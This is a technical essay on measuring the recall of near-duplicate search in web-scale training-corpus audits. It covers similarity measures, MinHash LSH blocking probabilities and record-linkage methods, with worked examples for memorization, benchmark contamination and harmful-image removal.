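# Estimating the recall of near-duplicate search in web-scale corpus audits

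## Near-duplicate search in web corpora and why it must skip most comparisons

A near-duplicate is a document or image that repeats most of another with small changes, such as a news story under a new headline, a product page with a different footer, or a photograph cropped and saved again. Developers train language models and image generators on corpora, which are collections of text or images that come mostly from the public web, where such copies are common. Auditors use near-duplicate search, which finds these copies, to limit how much text a model memorizes, to find test questions that leaked into the training data, and to remove copies of material already known to be harmful.

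A web-scale corpus has too many pairs of documents to compare them all, so every practical search compares a tiny fraction of the pairs and skips the rest. Some of the skipped pairs are true near-duplicates. A search's recall is the share of all true near-duplicate pairs that it finds. Recall is hard to estimate because it depends on how many near-duplicates are among the skipped pairs.

### Three audits, two kinds of search

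Removing repeated text from training data reduces memorization, a model's ability to reproduce passages of that data word for word. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the benefits of deduplication, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a training corpus in 36 languages, credits the finding to Lee and colleagues (2022). The web text behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the scale of the task. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 38.7 billion documents, deleted exact copies to reach 12.7 billion, and then deleted near-duplicates to reach 9.8 billion. They cite training efficiency and data quality as their reasons, not memorization, but an auditor worried about memorization would run the same kind of search.

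Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, and a model trained on those questions will score higher than its ability warrants. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence scanned all the training data of its six new models for items from 208 benchmarks. For the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, the team deleted any document that scored 0.85 or more on a measure of overlap. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the team had so far deleted 88,625 documents, which formed 197,149 pairs with benchmark items. It adds that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

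The harmful-content case concerns LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of captioned web images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported known abuse images among them. The investigators mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which reduce an image to a short code (a hash) and compare it with the codes of known images. The dataset's publisher, LAION (2024), then checked the whole dataset against lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. The cleaned version holds 5.5 billion text-image pairs, according to The Decoder. In a post quoted by 404 Media, LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, described the dataset only as cleaned of links known to LAION's partners.

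The Olmo 3 team searched a corpus against itself. They had no list of what to look for, and any document might duplicate any other. The K2 Team and LAION each searched a corpus for copies of items on a list, which is a much smaller job but can't find any other duplicates.

### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and containment

An auditor needs a number to say that one text "repeats most of" another. The usual method breaks each text into shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words or characters, and treats the text as the set of its shingles. For example, two ferry notices might read "The ferry leaves the north pier at noon" and "The ferry leaves the north pier at six on weekdays". Together they contain nine distinct three-word shingles.

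| Shingle | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| the ferry leaves | yes | yes |
| ferry leaves the | yes | yes |
| leaves the north | yes | yes |
| the north pier | yes | yes |
| north pier at | yes | yes |
| pier at noon | yes | |
| pier at six | | yes |
| at six on | | yes |
| six on weekdays | | yes |

Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles two documents share, divided by the number found in either:

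$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 0.56$$

If shingles are runs of two words instead of three, the same notices share 6 shingles out of 10, and their similarity rises to 0.60. Similarity therefore depends on the choice of shingle as well as on the texts.

Containment is the share of one document's shingles that also occur in the other, so its value depends on which document's shingles are counted. The second notice contains 5 of the first one's 6 shingles (0.83), while the first contains 5 of the second one's 8 (0.63). The choice between containment and Jaccard similarity matters most when the documents differ greatly in length. Suppose someone pastes the first notice word for word into a web page, which then has 1,000 different shingles in total. The Jaccard similarity of the notice and the page is 6/1,000, too low for any practical threshold to catch, but the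 containment of the notice in the page is 1.

A benchmark question on a long web page is exactly this situation, and the software for finding such questions scores a form of containment. The K2 Team used a modified version of decon, a tool that the Olmo 3 team wrote. If $U_e$ is the set of shingles in a benchmark item and $U_t$ the set in a stretch of training text, decon computes

$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

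where idf, the inverse document frequency, gives rare shingles more weight than common ones. With equal weights this is plain containment of the item in the text. As Ettinger and colleagues describe it, decon scores the question and the answer of an item separately, combines them (by default with weights of 0.75 and 0.25), and marks down short items, which can overlap with innocent text by chance.

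### The number of pairs

A corpus of $N$ documents contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The Olmo 3 corpus had 12.7 billion documents left after exact deduplication, or about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs.

Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts have identical hashes, so a program can group documents by hash without comparing any pair. Near-duplicates have different hashes, and the direct way to find them is to compare every pair of documents. Bore and colleagues timed this on a small sample of 3 million web documents. Comparing all 4.5 trillion pairs took five days on a machine with 32 processor cores, or roughly 10 million pairs per second, even though they compared short signatures instead of full texts. At that rate, the Olmo 3 corpus would take about 245,000 years on one such machine, or three months on a million of them.

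Searching a list of $m$ items against the corpus involves only $m \times N$ pairs. For a list of 100,000 items and the same corpus, that is $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ pairs, some 60,000 times fewer than comparing every pair within the corpus. If each comparison took the same time, 400 machines could finish in under four days. An auditor with enough machines could in principle compare every pair, but in practice list searches take shortcuts too. The K2 Team's program indexes every run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) in the benchmark questions and examines a training document closely only where one of those runs appears.

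### Candidates, verification and the two error rates

Blocking is any rule that selects a small subset of all pairs for comparison and drops the rest. The selected pairs are called candidate pairs. In the next step, verification, a program compares each candidate pair more closely and reports those whose members are similar enough.

The Olmo 3 team blocked its corpus in two stages. It first split the 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards of about equal size and searched each separately, which cut the total number of possible pairs to about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$. Within each shard, it used locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which puts similar documents in the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones, and treated only documents that shared a bucket as candidates. It then verified the candidates by calculating the Jaccard similarity of all pairs within each resulting cluster, except in clusters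 of 500 or more documents, where it applied a stricter round of hashing.

The search compared documents only within the same shard, so it missed every near-duplicate pair split across shards. If documents were assigned to the 32 shards without regard to content, any given pair had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard. The search could then have found only about 3% of all near-duplicate pairs, yet it deleted 2.9 billion documents. We can therefore infer very little from the large number of deletions about how many near-duplicate pairs the search missed.

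A match is a pair that has the relation the auditor is looking for, whether or not the search finds it. Precision is the share of reported pairs that are matches, and recall is the share of all matches that the search reports. Blocking recall is the share of matches that become candidate pairs. Verification can only discard candidates, so it cannot recover a match that blocking dropped, and recall can never exceed blocking recall.

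Precision is easy to check because people can read the reported pairs. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a decon scan of a corpus of 159.6 million machine-written documents. The scan reported 190 overlaps with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The developers read them and found that all 190 were false, so the scan's precision for that benchmark was zero.

An auditor cannot determine recall by reading the reported pairs, because its denominator includes the matches that the search missed, which are among the pairs nobody looked at. An auditor can compare every pair and count the matches only on a small corpus. Bore and colleagues did this with their 3 million documents, defining near-duplicates as pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or more. A standard LSH search of the same documents took two hours instead of five days and found 92% of the near-duplicates. On larger collections they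 had no exhaustive count, so they measured other methods against the LSH search, and those measurements do not account for near-duplicates that LSH missed.

### What record linkage already knows about blocking

Statisticians have faced the same problem for decades in record linkage, which means finding records that concern the same person, household or firm, within one file or across several. Names and addresses contain typing errors, people move and marry, and the files often lack a reliable common identity number. Two files of a million records each make $10^{12}$ pairs. According to *Approximate String Comparator Search Strategies for Very Large Administrative Lists* (Winkler, 2005), ten blocking passes (runs of the search, each with its own rule for choosing which pairs to compare) may compare only $10^7$ to $10^8$ of them.

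Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, describes how the bureau skipped most comparisons when it matched a follow-up survey to the 1990 census. The first pass compared only people in the same small area whose surnames began with the same letter, and the second used the street name instead of the surname. In one example, the two passes compared 120,000 and 700,000 pairs, out of as many as 100 million. Clerks and field workers had also identified matches independently, so the bureau knew that the two passes had missed up to 800. Finding a sizeable part of these might have taken eight or more further passes and another 10 million comparisons. In such linkages, the first pass may find 40–70% of all the matches that will ever be found, and the fourth perhaps 1%.

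The share of matches that a set of passes misses depends on the data. Winkler roughly estimates it at 0.5–2% for very good files on people, about 10% for poorer ones, and 60% or more for lists of businesses, where the same business may appear under entirely different names and addresses. With a range this wide, it is risky to assume that a typical loss rate applies to web text.

Dasylva and Goussanou (2022), in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, write that analysts almost never report how many matches blocking lost in a particular linkage. They cite one of the few exceptions, a search for duplicates among the 176,000 business records in a frame (a list from which statisticians draw survey samples). The analysts estimated that the frame held 3,219 matches, of which 3,050 passed the blocking rules. The rules excluded the other 169, or 5.25%, so those pairs were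 never compared. Dasylva and Goussanou consider this loss "not negligible" beside the total error rates that linkage studies usually report.

The same example shows why reading a sample of the rejected pairs is a poor way to measure recall. A frame of 176,000 records has about 15.5 billion pairs. If 169 matches were missed, a reviewer sampling rejected pairs at random would have to read about 90 million to find each one. It is far easier to measure the opposite error, the share of non-matches that blocking lets through. Because nearly all pairs are non-matches, this share is close to the number of candidate pairs divided by the number of all pairs, and a computer can count both.

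Buying more computing power and loosening the blocking rules helps only up to a point. Dasylva and Goussanou warn that matches can then become so rare among the candidates that statistical models can no longer separate them from non-matches.

Most methods for estimating recall come from record linkage, and a difference in how the two fields define a match affects all of them. In record linkage, two records match if they concern the same entity. That is a fact outside the files, and a field worker can sometimes check it in person. Corpus auditors often define a match by a similarity threshold instead, so a program can determine whether any pair matches from the two texts alone, without a clerk. But the set of matches then depends on the definition. At a threshold of 0.6, the two ferry notices match with two-word shingles but not with three-word shingles. The Olmo 3 team aimed at a similarity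 of 0.80 for web pages and 0.75 for scientific PDFs. A recall of 95% at one threshold does not determine the recall at another.

List searches fall between the two. Decon's documentation describes its goal as deciding whether a training text derives directly from a benchmark item, and a search for known abuse images tries to decide whether an image is a copy of one. These are questions about origin, much like those in record linkage. The overlap score or image hash is only a proxy for the answer, so a search can find every pair above its threshold and still miss copies.

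## Deciding what counts as a match and which recall to measure

Recall is the share of all matches that a search finds, so it is undefined until the auditor has chosen what makes a pair a match, which unit to count, and which population of documents to cover. Changing only the unit can move the recall of one search from 99% to 2%, as an example below shows.

### Three possible targets

The simplest way to define a match is with a similarity threshold. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish texts printed between 1800 and 1918, Kocur (2026) treated two documents as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their five-word shingles was at least 0.8. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it can match documents because they share a template, and it can miss true copies.

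Recall can also be measured against the pairs that a careful reader would call copies. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, collected American newspaper articles from 1920 to 1977, when many papers printed the same wire stories. They counted two articles as duplicates if both came from the same original, however much local editors had cut them or scanning software had garbled them. The duplicate pairs in their test set had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.30 on three-word shingles, and 19% shared no ten-word run. A search that requires a shared ten-word run could therefore find at most 81% of these pairs, even if it compared every article with every other.

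In the same experiment, Silcock and colleagues scored each method by how well its groups of articles agreed with the human ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. LSH scored 73.7. Comparing the shingle overlap of every pair, without blocking, scored 75.0. A neural network trained on labelled pairs scored 91.5. Most of the error in the LSH search therefore came from using shingle overlap as a stand-in for copying, and very little came from the pairs that blocking skipped.

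The auditor may instead care about an effect, such as memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added altered copies of 100-token passages to training data and measured how much each one contributed to memorization of the original. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, depending on the model. If the replacements fall at random, about 56 of the passage's 96 five-token shingles survive, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.41. A passage search with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 would miss this copy, even though it contributes more than half as much to memorization as an exact one. Paraphrases contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and the researchers attribute most of that to words the paraphrases still shared with the original. A reader might call such a paraphrase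 a copy even though it adds little to memorization.

A search can find every match under its rule and still miss text the rule was meant to catch. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The deletion had perfect recall for exact matches, yet the new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the 40% were predictable sequences, such as counting, which a model can complete without having seen a copy. Others had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data.

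For benchmarks, the effect of contamination is a higher score. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, judge a definition of contamination by its estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items the definition counts as clean. Across 13 benchmarks and 7 models, they found that two common choices miss contaminated items: requiring shared runs longer than eight tokens, and ignoring runs that are rare in the training data. This evidence is correlational, since the clean items may simply be harder. The gain also differs between models, so the set of matches and the recall can change even when the corpus stays the same.

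I think the purpose of the audit should decide the target, with the threshold as a tool for approximating it.

 

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines such a target precisely. It fixes a passage length, a distance measure and a tolerance, and counts a passage as part of the training data if the data contain any passage of that length within the tolerance of it.

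### How the losses multiply

Most searches apply a similarity threshold even when the auditor cares about copying or its effects. Let $M$ mean that a pair is a match in the auditor's sense, $T$ that its similarity meets the threshold, $C$ that it becomes a candidate pair, and $V$ that it passes verification. The share of matches that get through all three steps is

$$R = P(T \mid M) \times P(C \mid T, M) \times P(V \mid C, T, M)$$

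Take 1,000 true matches and suppose the three factors are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. The threshold admits 800 of the matches, blocking keeps 736 of those, and verification reports 714:

$$0.80 \times 0.92 \times 0.97 \approx 0.71$$

This search's recall is 89% (0.92 × 0.97) for pairs that meet its own rule, but 71% for all the matches the audit needs to find, because 200 of the 286 missed matches never met the threshold. Comparing every pair would raise the latter only to 78%.

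Each factor applies to the matches that survived the previous step. If an auditor measures blocking recall on all pairs above the threshold, including pages that share only a template, the second factor will be right only if blocking keeps the template-only pairs at the same rate as the true matches.

The formula leaves out two ways of finding a match. If verification relies on estimated similarities, a few matches below the threshold will pass because of estimation error. Clustering can also recover pairs that blocking dropped, although Steorts and Shrivastava (2018), in *Probabilistic Blocking with An Application to the Syrian Conflict*, treat such losses as final. For example, if blocking drops the pair A–C but the program links A to B and B to C, putting all three in one cluster recovers A–C.

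### Choosing between Jaccard similarity and containment

The wrong similarity measure can bring the first factor close to zero. Consider a 60-word benchmark question quoted in full on a web page. The question has 58 three-word shingles, all of which occur on the page, so the Jaccard similarity is 58 divided by the number of shingles on the page. The similarity reaches 0.8 only if the page has at most 72 shingles, or about 74 words. A search with a threshold of 0.8 will miss the question on any page that adds more than 14 words to it. Containment does not fall as the page grows, so a benchmark audit should use it instead.

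Containment also finds copies that fall just below a Jaccard threshold. After removing duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, Kocur set aside 2,944 documents for testing. For 51 of them, at least 90% of the document also occurred in the training documents. These included newspaper issues catalogued twice, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, and books that two libraries had each scanned.

Kocur counted a shingle if it occurred anywhere in the training documents. This is a cautious way to keep test data separate, but a high score does not prove that any single document contains a copy, because the shingles may come from many different documents. Singh and colleagues met the same problem with benchmark items full of stock phrases. They scored only the longest matching run, which generally worked better than adding up all the matching runs.

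For deleting whole documents, Jaccard similarity has advantages over containment. Containment would match a long page to a short notice it quotes, and deleting that page would also remove other text the developer may want to keep. Containment also works badly with clustering, since two unrelated pages that quote the same notice would end up in one cluster.

### Pairs, documents, clusters and list items

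Suppose a corpus holds 100 copies of one page and 2 copies each of 50 other pages. The large group contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 matching pairs and each small group contains one, for a total of 5,000. A search finds the whole large group and misses all 50 small ones. The table gives the search's recall in four units. Surplus documents are those left over after keeping one from each group. The last row assumes a list with one entry for each of the 51 pages, and counts an entry as found if the search finds at least one copy.

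| Unit | Total | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 5,000 | 4,950 | 99% |
| Surplus documents | 149 | 99 | 66% |
| Clusters | 51 | 1 | 2% |
| List items | 51 | 1 | 2% |

A search that found only the 50 small groups would have a pair recall of 1% and a cluster recall of 98%. The number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size, so large groups dominate pair recall. Barnes (2015), in *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results*, warns that pair recall can look too good for this reason.

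Cluster recall has the opposite fault. Its strict form counts a cluster only if the search reproduces it exactly, so losing one of the 100 copies would reduce the result from 1 in 51 to zero, while list-item recall would not change. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) also covers B-cubed recall, a compromise that gives partial credit for each document based on the share of its true group that the search keeps with it. If each group has equal weight, the search in the table scores 51%.

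Pair recall also depends on whether the auditor counts before or after clustering. In a group of 100 copies, a chain of 99 links covers only 2% of the pairs, but clustering joins all the copies and raises pair recall to 100%. *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution* (Barnes, Miller and Dubrawski, 2015) proves that the expected recall on labelled pairs is a lower bound on pair recall after merging. The proof assumes that merging never separates a pair that matched directly, and that the labelled matches are representative. Merging can greatly reduce precision, however, because one false link joins two whole groups.

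Surplus documents are the natural unit for an audit of memorization, since each one is a repetition the developer could have removed. The auditor should report the recall of surplus documents separately for small and large groups. Silcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which models regenerated passages about 1,000 times as often if they occurred ten times in the training data rather than once. By that measure, missing the group of 100 is much worse than missing 50 groups of two.

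Whole documents may still be too coarse a unit for measuring memorization, because documents that differ overall can share passages. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a training corpus whose developers had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. They picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each, word for word, and estimated that each had some 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits. Such passages are not typical, but the corpus contains more than 700,000 passages that occur at least 1,000 times. An audit of memorization should therefore count passages as well as documents.

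A benchmark audit should count list items rather than copies, because a benchmark score is an average over items and Singh and colleagues found that even one occurrence in the training data can matter. A search needs to find only one copy to flag an item as contaminated, but it must find every copy to clean the training data. A team that deletes documents should therefore report the share of items for which it found every copy.

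In a search for known harmful images, every remaining copy is a failure, and there is no reason to keep one from each group. Each image or link in the corpus therefore counts separately toward recall. If the 51 pages in the example were harmful, the search would have found 100 of 200 copies, a recall of 50%.

### Which matches belong in the total

Including exact copies in a recall estimate can hide poor recall of near-duplicates. The Olmo 3 team deleted 26.0 billion exact copies and then 2.9 billion near-duplicates. Suppose its near-duplicate search missed as many documents as it deleted. Recall would be 50% for surplus near-duplicates but 91% for all surplus documents. An auditor should therefore state whether the estimate includes exact copies and which languages, sources and parts of the corpus it covers.

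Binette, York and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, say which population each of their estimates describes. They studied PatentsView, a service that works out which American patents belong to the same inventor. Its estimated pair recall was 95% or 96% for inventors sampled from all patents since 1976, 94% for Israeli inventors up to 1999, and 91% for a set of 95 American inventors. The last figure has a standard deviation of five points, so the real differences may be small.

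In their simulations, precision calculated only within a sample of inventors was up to 37 points too high, because most opportunities for false links lie outside the sample. Recall calculated the same way was off by less than half a point on average. Recall depends only on true matches, so a small sample can represent a huge corpus if the auditor draws it at random and allows for the effect of group size on the chance of selection.

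### Labelling matches and allowing for the judge's errors

When the target is copying as a reader would see it, someone has to label pairs using written criteria that settle the hard cases in advance. Silcock and colleagues did not count two articles as duplicates if they shared a quotation but came from different originals, or if one was an update of the other with breaking news. An auditor of memorization might count the updated article as a duplicate, since the two versions share most of their text.

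The student reviewers started from groups that a program had formed with a very loose overlap rule. They split incorrect groups, merged groups that belonged together, and then read every article that was still ungrouped. Without this last step, the labels would have left out duplicates that the program had missed.

Two reviewers agreed on 98.1% of a set of 8,512 pairs. Raw agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are when most pairs are obvious non-matches. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 90.9 out of 100. Recall depends more on how often one reviewer agrees when the other calls a pair a match. If both reviewers accepted about the same number of pairs, the agreement rate and kappa imply that this happened about 92% of the time, and that each reviewer called roughly 12% of the pairs matches.

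A judge who overlooks matches does not necessarily bias recall. Let $R$ be the true recall, $s_f$ the share of matches that the judge recognises among those the search found, and $s_m$ the share among those it missed. The estimate will be

$$\hat{R} = \frac{s_f R}{s_f R + s_m (1-R)}$$

If a judge recognises the same share of the found matches as of the missed ones, the judge's errors don't bias the recall estimate. But the matches that a search misses tend to be heavily edited or garbled, which also makes them harder for a person to recognise. If the true recall is 71% and a judge recognises 98% of the found matches and 70% of the missed ones, the estimate will be 77%.

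The two PatentsView reviewers worked independently, and their labels gave almost the same recall, but they could still have missed the same matches. Both started with the system's own list of each inventor's patents and then searched for missing ones. Binette and colleagues did not expect the reviewers to find every missing patent, and warn that the recall estimates may be slightly too high.

False acceptances push the estimate the other way, and even a low rate of them among rejected pairs can make it far too low. In the frame of business records discussed earlier, blocking kept 3,050 matches and lost 169 among some 15.5 billion pairs. If a judge wrongly accepted one non-match in a million, that would add about 15,500 false matches to the 169, and blocking recall would appear to be 16% instead of 95%.

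If a match is defined by its effect on a model, it has to be labeled by experiment, which can also produce false positives and false negatives. Cooper and colleagues tested whether a language model could complete Wikipedia passages word for word. With ten-token endings, it completed passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it, so a correct completion of that length is weak evidence that the training data contains a copy. A failed completion is no evidence that the passage was absent, because models do not memorize everything they train on. An auditor who labels matches this way needs a comparison group of passages that the model cannot have seen.

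## Designing the blocking and calculating the recall it should have

Most developers who remove near-duplicates from text use MinHash LSH for blocking. *SEDD* (2025) calls it the de facto standard for language-model data, and *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash. The method is useful to auditors because they can calculate, from two settings, the probability that a pair of any given similarity will become a candidate. They usually can't turn that into a recall figure, because they don't know how similar the true matches are.

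### How MinHash LSH selects candidates

MinHash replaces a document's set of shingles with a short list of numbers, the document's signature. To get the first number, a program hashes every shingle, which in effect gives each one a random number, and keeps the smallest. It repeats this with a different hash function for each remaining number.

The signatures of two documents agree at any one position with probability equal to the documents' Jaccard similarity. For example, the two ferry notices contain nine distinct three-word shingles between them and share five. Each of the nine is equally likely to receive the smallest number at a given position. If a shared shingle receives it, both notices keep that number and their signatures agree there. Otherwise, only one notice contains the shingle, so the signatures differ. The probability of agreement is therefore 5/9.

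The program next divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values. Two documents become a candidate pair if all $r$ values agree in at least one band. For a pair with similarity $s$, all the values in a given band agree with probability $s^r$, so the band fails with probability $1 - s^r$. All $b$ bands fail with probability $(1 - s^r)^b$, which gives

$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

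With 8 bands of 8 values, the ferry notices would become a candidate pair about 7% of the time. Adding bands gives every pair more chances to agree, while adding values to each band makes agreement harder, especially for dissimilar pairs. The probability of becoming a candidate pair follows an S-shaped curve as similarity increases, staying near zero at first, then rising steeply and levelling off near one.

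### What a threshold of 0.8 means

The settings vary widely. Kocur used 8 bands of 8 for the Polish corpus. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) used 14 bands of 8 to merge existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) used 14 bands of 9 on DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) used 20 bands of 13 on mathematical web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 on the Olmo 3 web text. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) used 16 bands of 4 on a Somali corpus.

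The table gives the probability, calculated from the formula, that a pair becomes a candidate at three levels of similarity. The last column shows how similar a pair must be to have a 95% chance of becoming a candidate.

| Corpus | Bands × values | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 | Similarity for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 20 × 13 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 8 × 8 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.989 | 0.86 |
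| DCLM-baseline | 14 × 9 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 web text | 26 × 11 | 0.41 | 0.90 | >0.999 | 0.82 |
| AraMix, TurMix, HinMix | 14 × 8 | 0.56 | 0.92 | >0.999 | 0.81 |
| SomaliWeb | 16 × 4 | 0.99 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.64 |

All these developers except Fang and colleagues give 0.8 as their similarity threshold, but the chance that blocking keeps a pair at exactly that similarity ranges from 68% to almost 100%. Some projects, such as Kocur's, use the threshold only as a cut-off for verification. For Nemotron-CC-Math, 0.8 describes the blocking itself. A common rule of thumb puts the steep part of the curve near $(1/b)^{1/r}$, which is 0.79 for $b = 20$ bands of $r = 13$ hashes. A pair with that similarity has only a 64% chance of becoming a candidate.

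The column for 0.8 is still useful to an auditor who defines a match as any pair with a similarity of at least 0.8. Because the curve rises with similarity, every such pair has at least the probability in that column, so Kocur's expected blocking recall for these pairs is at least 77%. There is no such minimum if a match means a copy as a reader would judge it, since true copies can have any similarity.

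Auditors should recalculate published probabilities. *SomaliWeb v1* gives the chance of keeping a pair with similarity 0.8 as 0.984, but its own formula and settings give 0.9998. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues swap the usual meanings of $b$ and $r$, so a reader who assumed the usual meanings would calculate a probability of 14% instead of 68%.

The formula also changes if a pair must match in more than one band. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a search of source code with 17 bands of 15, in which a pair must share at least one, two or three bands, depending on the file type. At a similarity of 0.8, a pair has a 46%, 12% or 2% chance of meeting these requirements. At 0.9, the chance is 98%, 89% or 71%. Requiring more shared bands helps prevent false matches, but an auditor who overlooked the requirement could overestimate recall many times over.

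### Averaging the curve over the true matches

Expected blocking recall is the average of the curve over all the true matches. If $p(s)$ is the share of matches with similarity $s$, then

$$R_{\text{blocking}} = \sum_s p(s)\left[1 - (1 - s^r)^b\right]$$

Two invented corpora each contain 1,000 true matches, and we apply the Olmo 3 setting of 26 bands of 11 to both. In the first, most copies differ only in a header or footer. In the second, editors have rewritten much of what they copied.

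| Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate | Light edits: matches | Light edits: kept | Heavy edits: matches | Heavy edits: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | >0.999 | 600 | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 200 | 181 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 200 | 81 | 300 | 122 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 45 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 862 | 1,000 | 357 |

The same search has a blocking recall of 86% on one corpus and 36% on the other. The average similarity of the matches would not be enough to predict these figures. If every match had a similarity of 0.8, recall would be 90%. If half had a similarity of 0.65 and half had 0.95, the average would still be 0.8, but recall would be 60%.

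In the heavily edited corpus, estimating $p(s)$ from the pairs the search found would give an expected recall of 66% instead of 36%, because the search has already missed most of the less similar matches. Giving more weight to found pairs that had a low chance of selection can correct part of this error, but the estimate then depends on the few such pairs that the search happens to find. At a similarity of 0.3, the average for the newspaper duplicates that Silcock and colleagues studied, a pair would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of becoming a candidate, so a search at this setting would probably find no such pairs to weight.

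### Recall against the number of comparisons

An auditor could raise recall by using more bands or fewer values per band, but the search would have to compare more pairs. Researchers in record linkage measure this workload with the reduction ratio, the share of all possible pairs that blocking discards.

Suppose two unrelated web pages have a similarity of 0.1 because they share menus and legal notices. With SomaliWeb's 16 bands of 4, the pages have a 1 in 625 chance of becoming a candidate pair. With Olmo 3's 26 bands of 11, the chance is about 1 in 3.8 billion. The first setting is practical for a small corpus. In a corpus of billions of pages, nearly all pairs are unrelated, and it would produce too many extra candidates to check.

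A reduction ratio that sounds high can also leave too many pairs to compare at this scale. A rule that discarded 99.97% of the pairs in the Olmo 3 corpus would leave about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$. One machine would take 77 years to compare them at the speed that Bore and colleagues measured.

### Choosing passes that fail on different matches

*A Comparison of Blocking Methods for Record Linkage* (Steorts, Ventura and colleagues, 2014) shows how several weak rules can combine into a strong one. The researchers tested blocking on 10,000 artificial records with names and dates of birth, a tenth of which were duplicates with one error each.

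| Records become candidates if they agree on | Recall | Reduction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year of birth | 59.3% | 99.99% |
| Year of birth | 84.2% | 98.75% |
| Day of birth | 86.1% | 96.74% |
| Month of birth | 88.4% | 91.70% |
| At least one of day, month and year | 100% | 87.61% |

The last row is equivalent to three passes, one for each part of the date. Each pass alone loses 12–16% of the matches. Together they lose none, but only because the researchers made the data with at most one error per record, so the day, month and year are never all wrong.

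In other artificial files, each duplicate had five errors. In the file with 10% duplicates, blocking on gender, city or postal code kept only 32–33% of the matches. Two passes, one on first names and one on last names, together kept 27%. Accepting agreement on any field raised recall to 93% but discarded only 41% of the pairs. When errors are concentrated in the same records, the passes tend to miss the same matches.

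Steorts and colleagues also tried two blocking methods based on hashing. One used MinHash bands and then split the results into blocks of at most 500 records. The other grouped records by their weighted shingle counts. On the cleaner file, the best simple rules beat both. On the files with more errors, the hashing methods usually beat the simple rules if well tuned. Tuning mattered a great deal, but the researchers needed labelled matches to find this out. On the cleaner file, the MinHash method's recall peaked with five-character shingles and was below 40% with shorter ones.

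These results do not transfer directly to web text. Web pages have few reliable fields, and an auditor seldom has labels for tuning. Some of the best rules in the comparison, including one that kept all the matches and discarded 99.97% of the pairs, also required a quick check of every pair of records. A web-scale search has too many pairs for even a quick check of each.

The principle that passes should miss different matches also applies to web corpora, though this conclusion comes from reasoning rather than a published test. Two passes with 80% recall each will together find 96% of the matches if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. The best second pass is therefore the one that finds the most matches that the first pass missed, even if its own recall is low.

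Running MinHash again with new hash functions helps mainly near the threshold. With 26 bands of 11, a second run raises the chance of keeping a pair from 90% to 99% at a similarity of 0.8, but only from 9% to 17% at 0.6. To find less similar pairs, the auditor needs a different kind of pass.

Shorter shingles help when small changes are scattered through a text. Suppose scanning software misreads one word in 20, at random, in one of two copies of an article. The copies have an expected similarity of about 0.63 on five-word shingles, 0.75 on three-word shingles and 0.82 on two-word shingles. With 14 bands of 8, the chance of keeping the pair rises from 30% to 77% to 96%. Shorter shingles also make unrelated documents look more alike, so this pass produces more false candidates.

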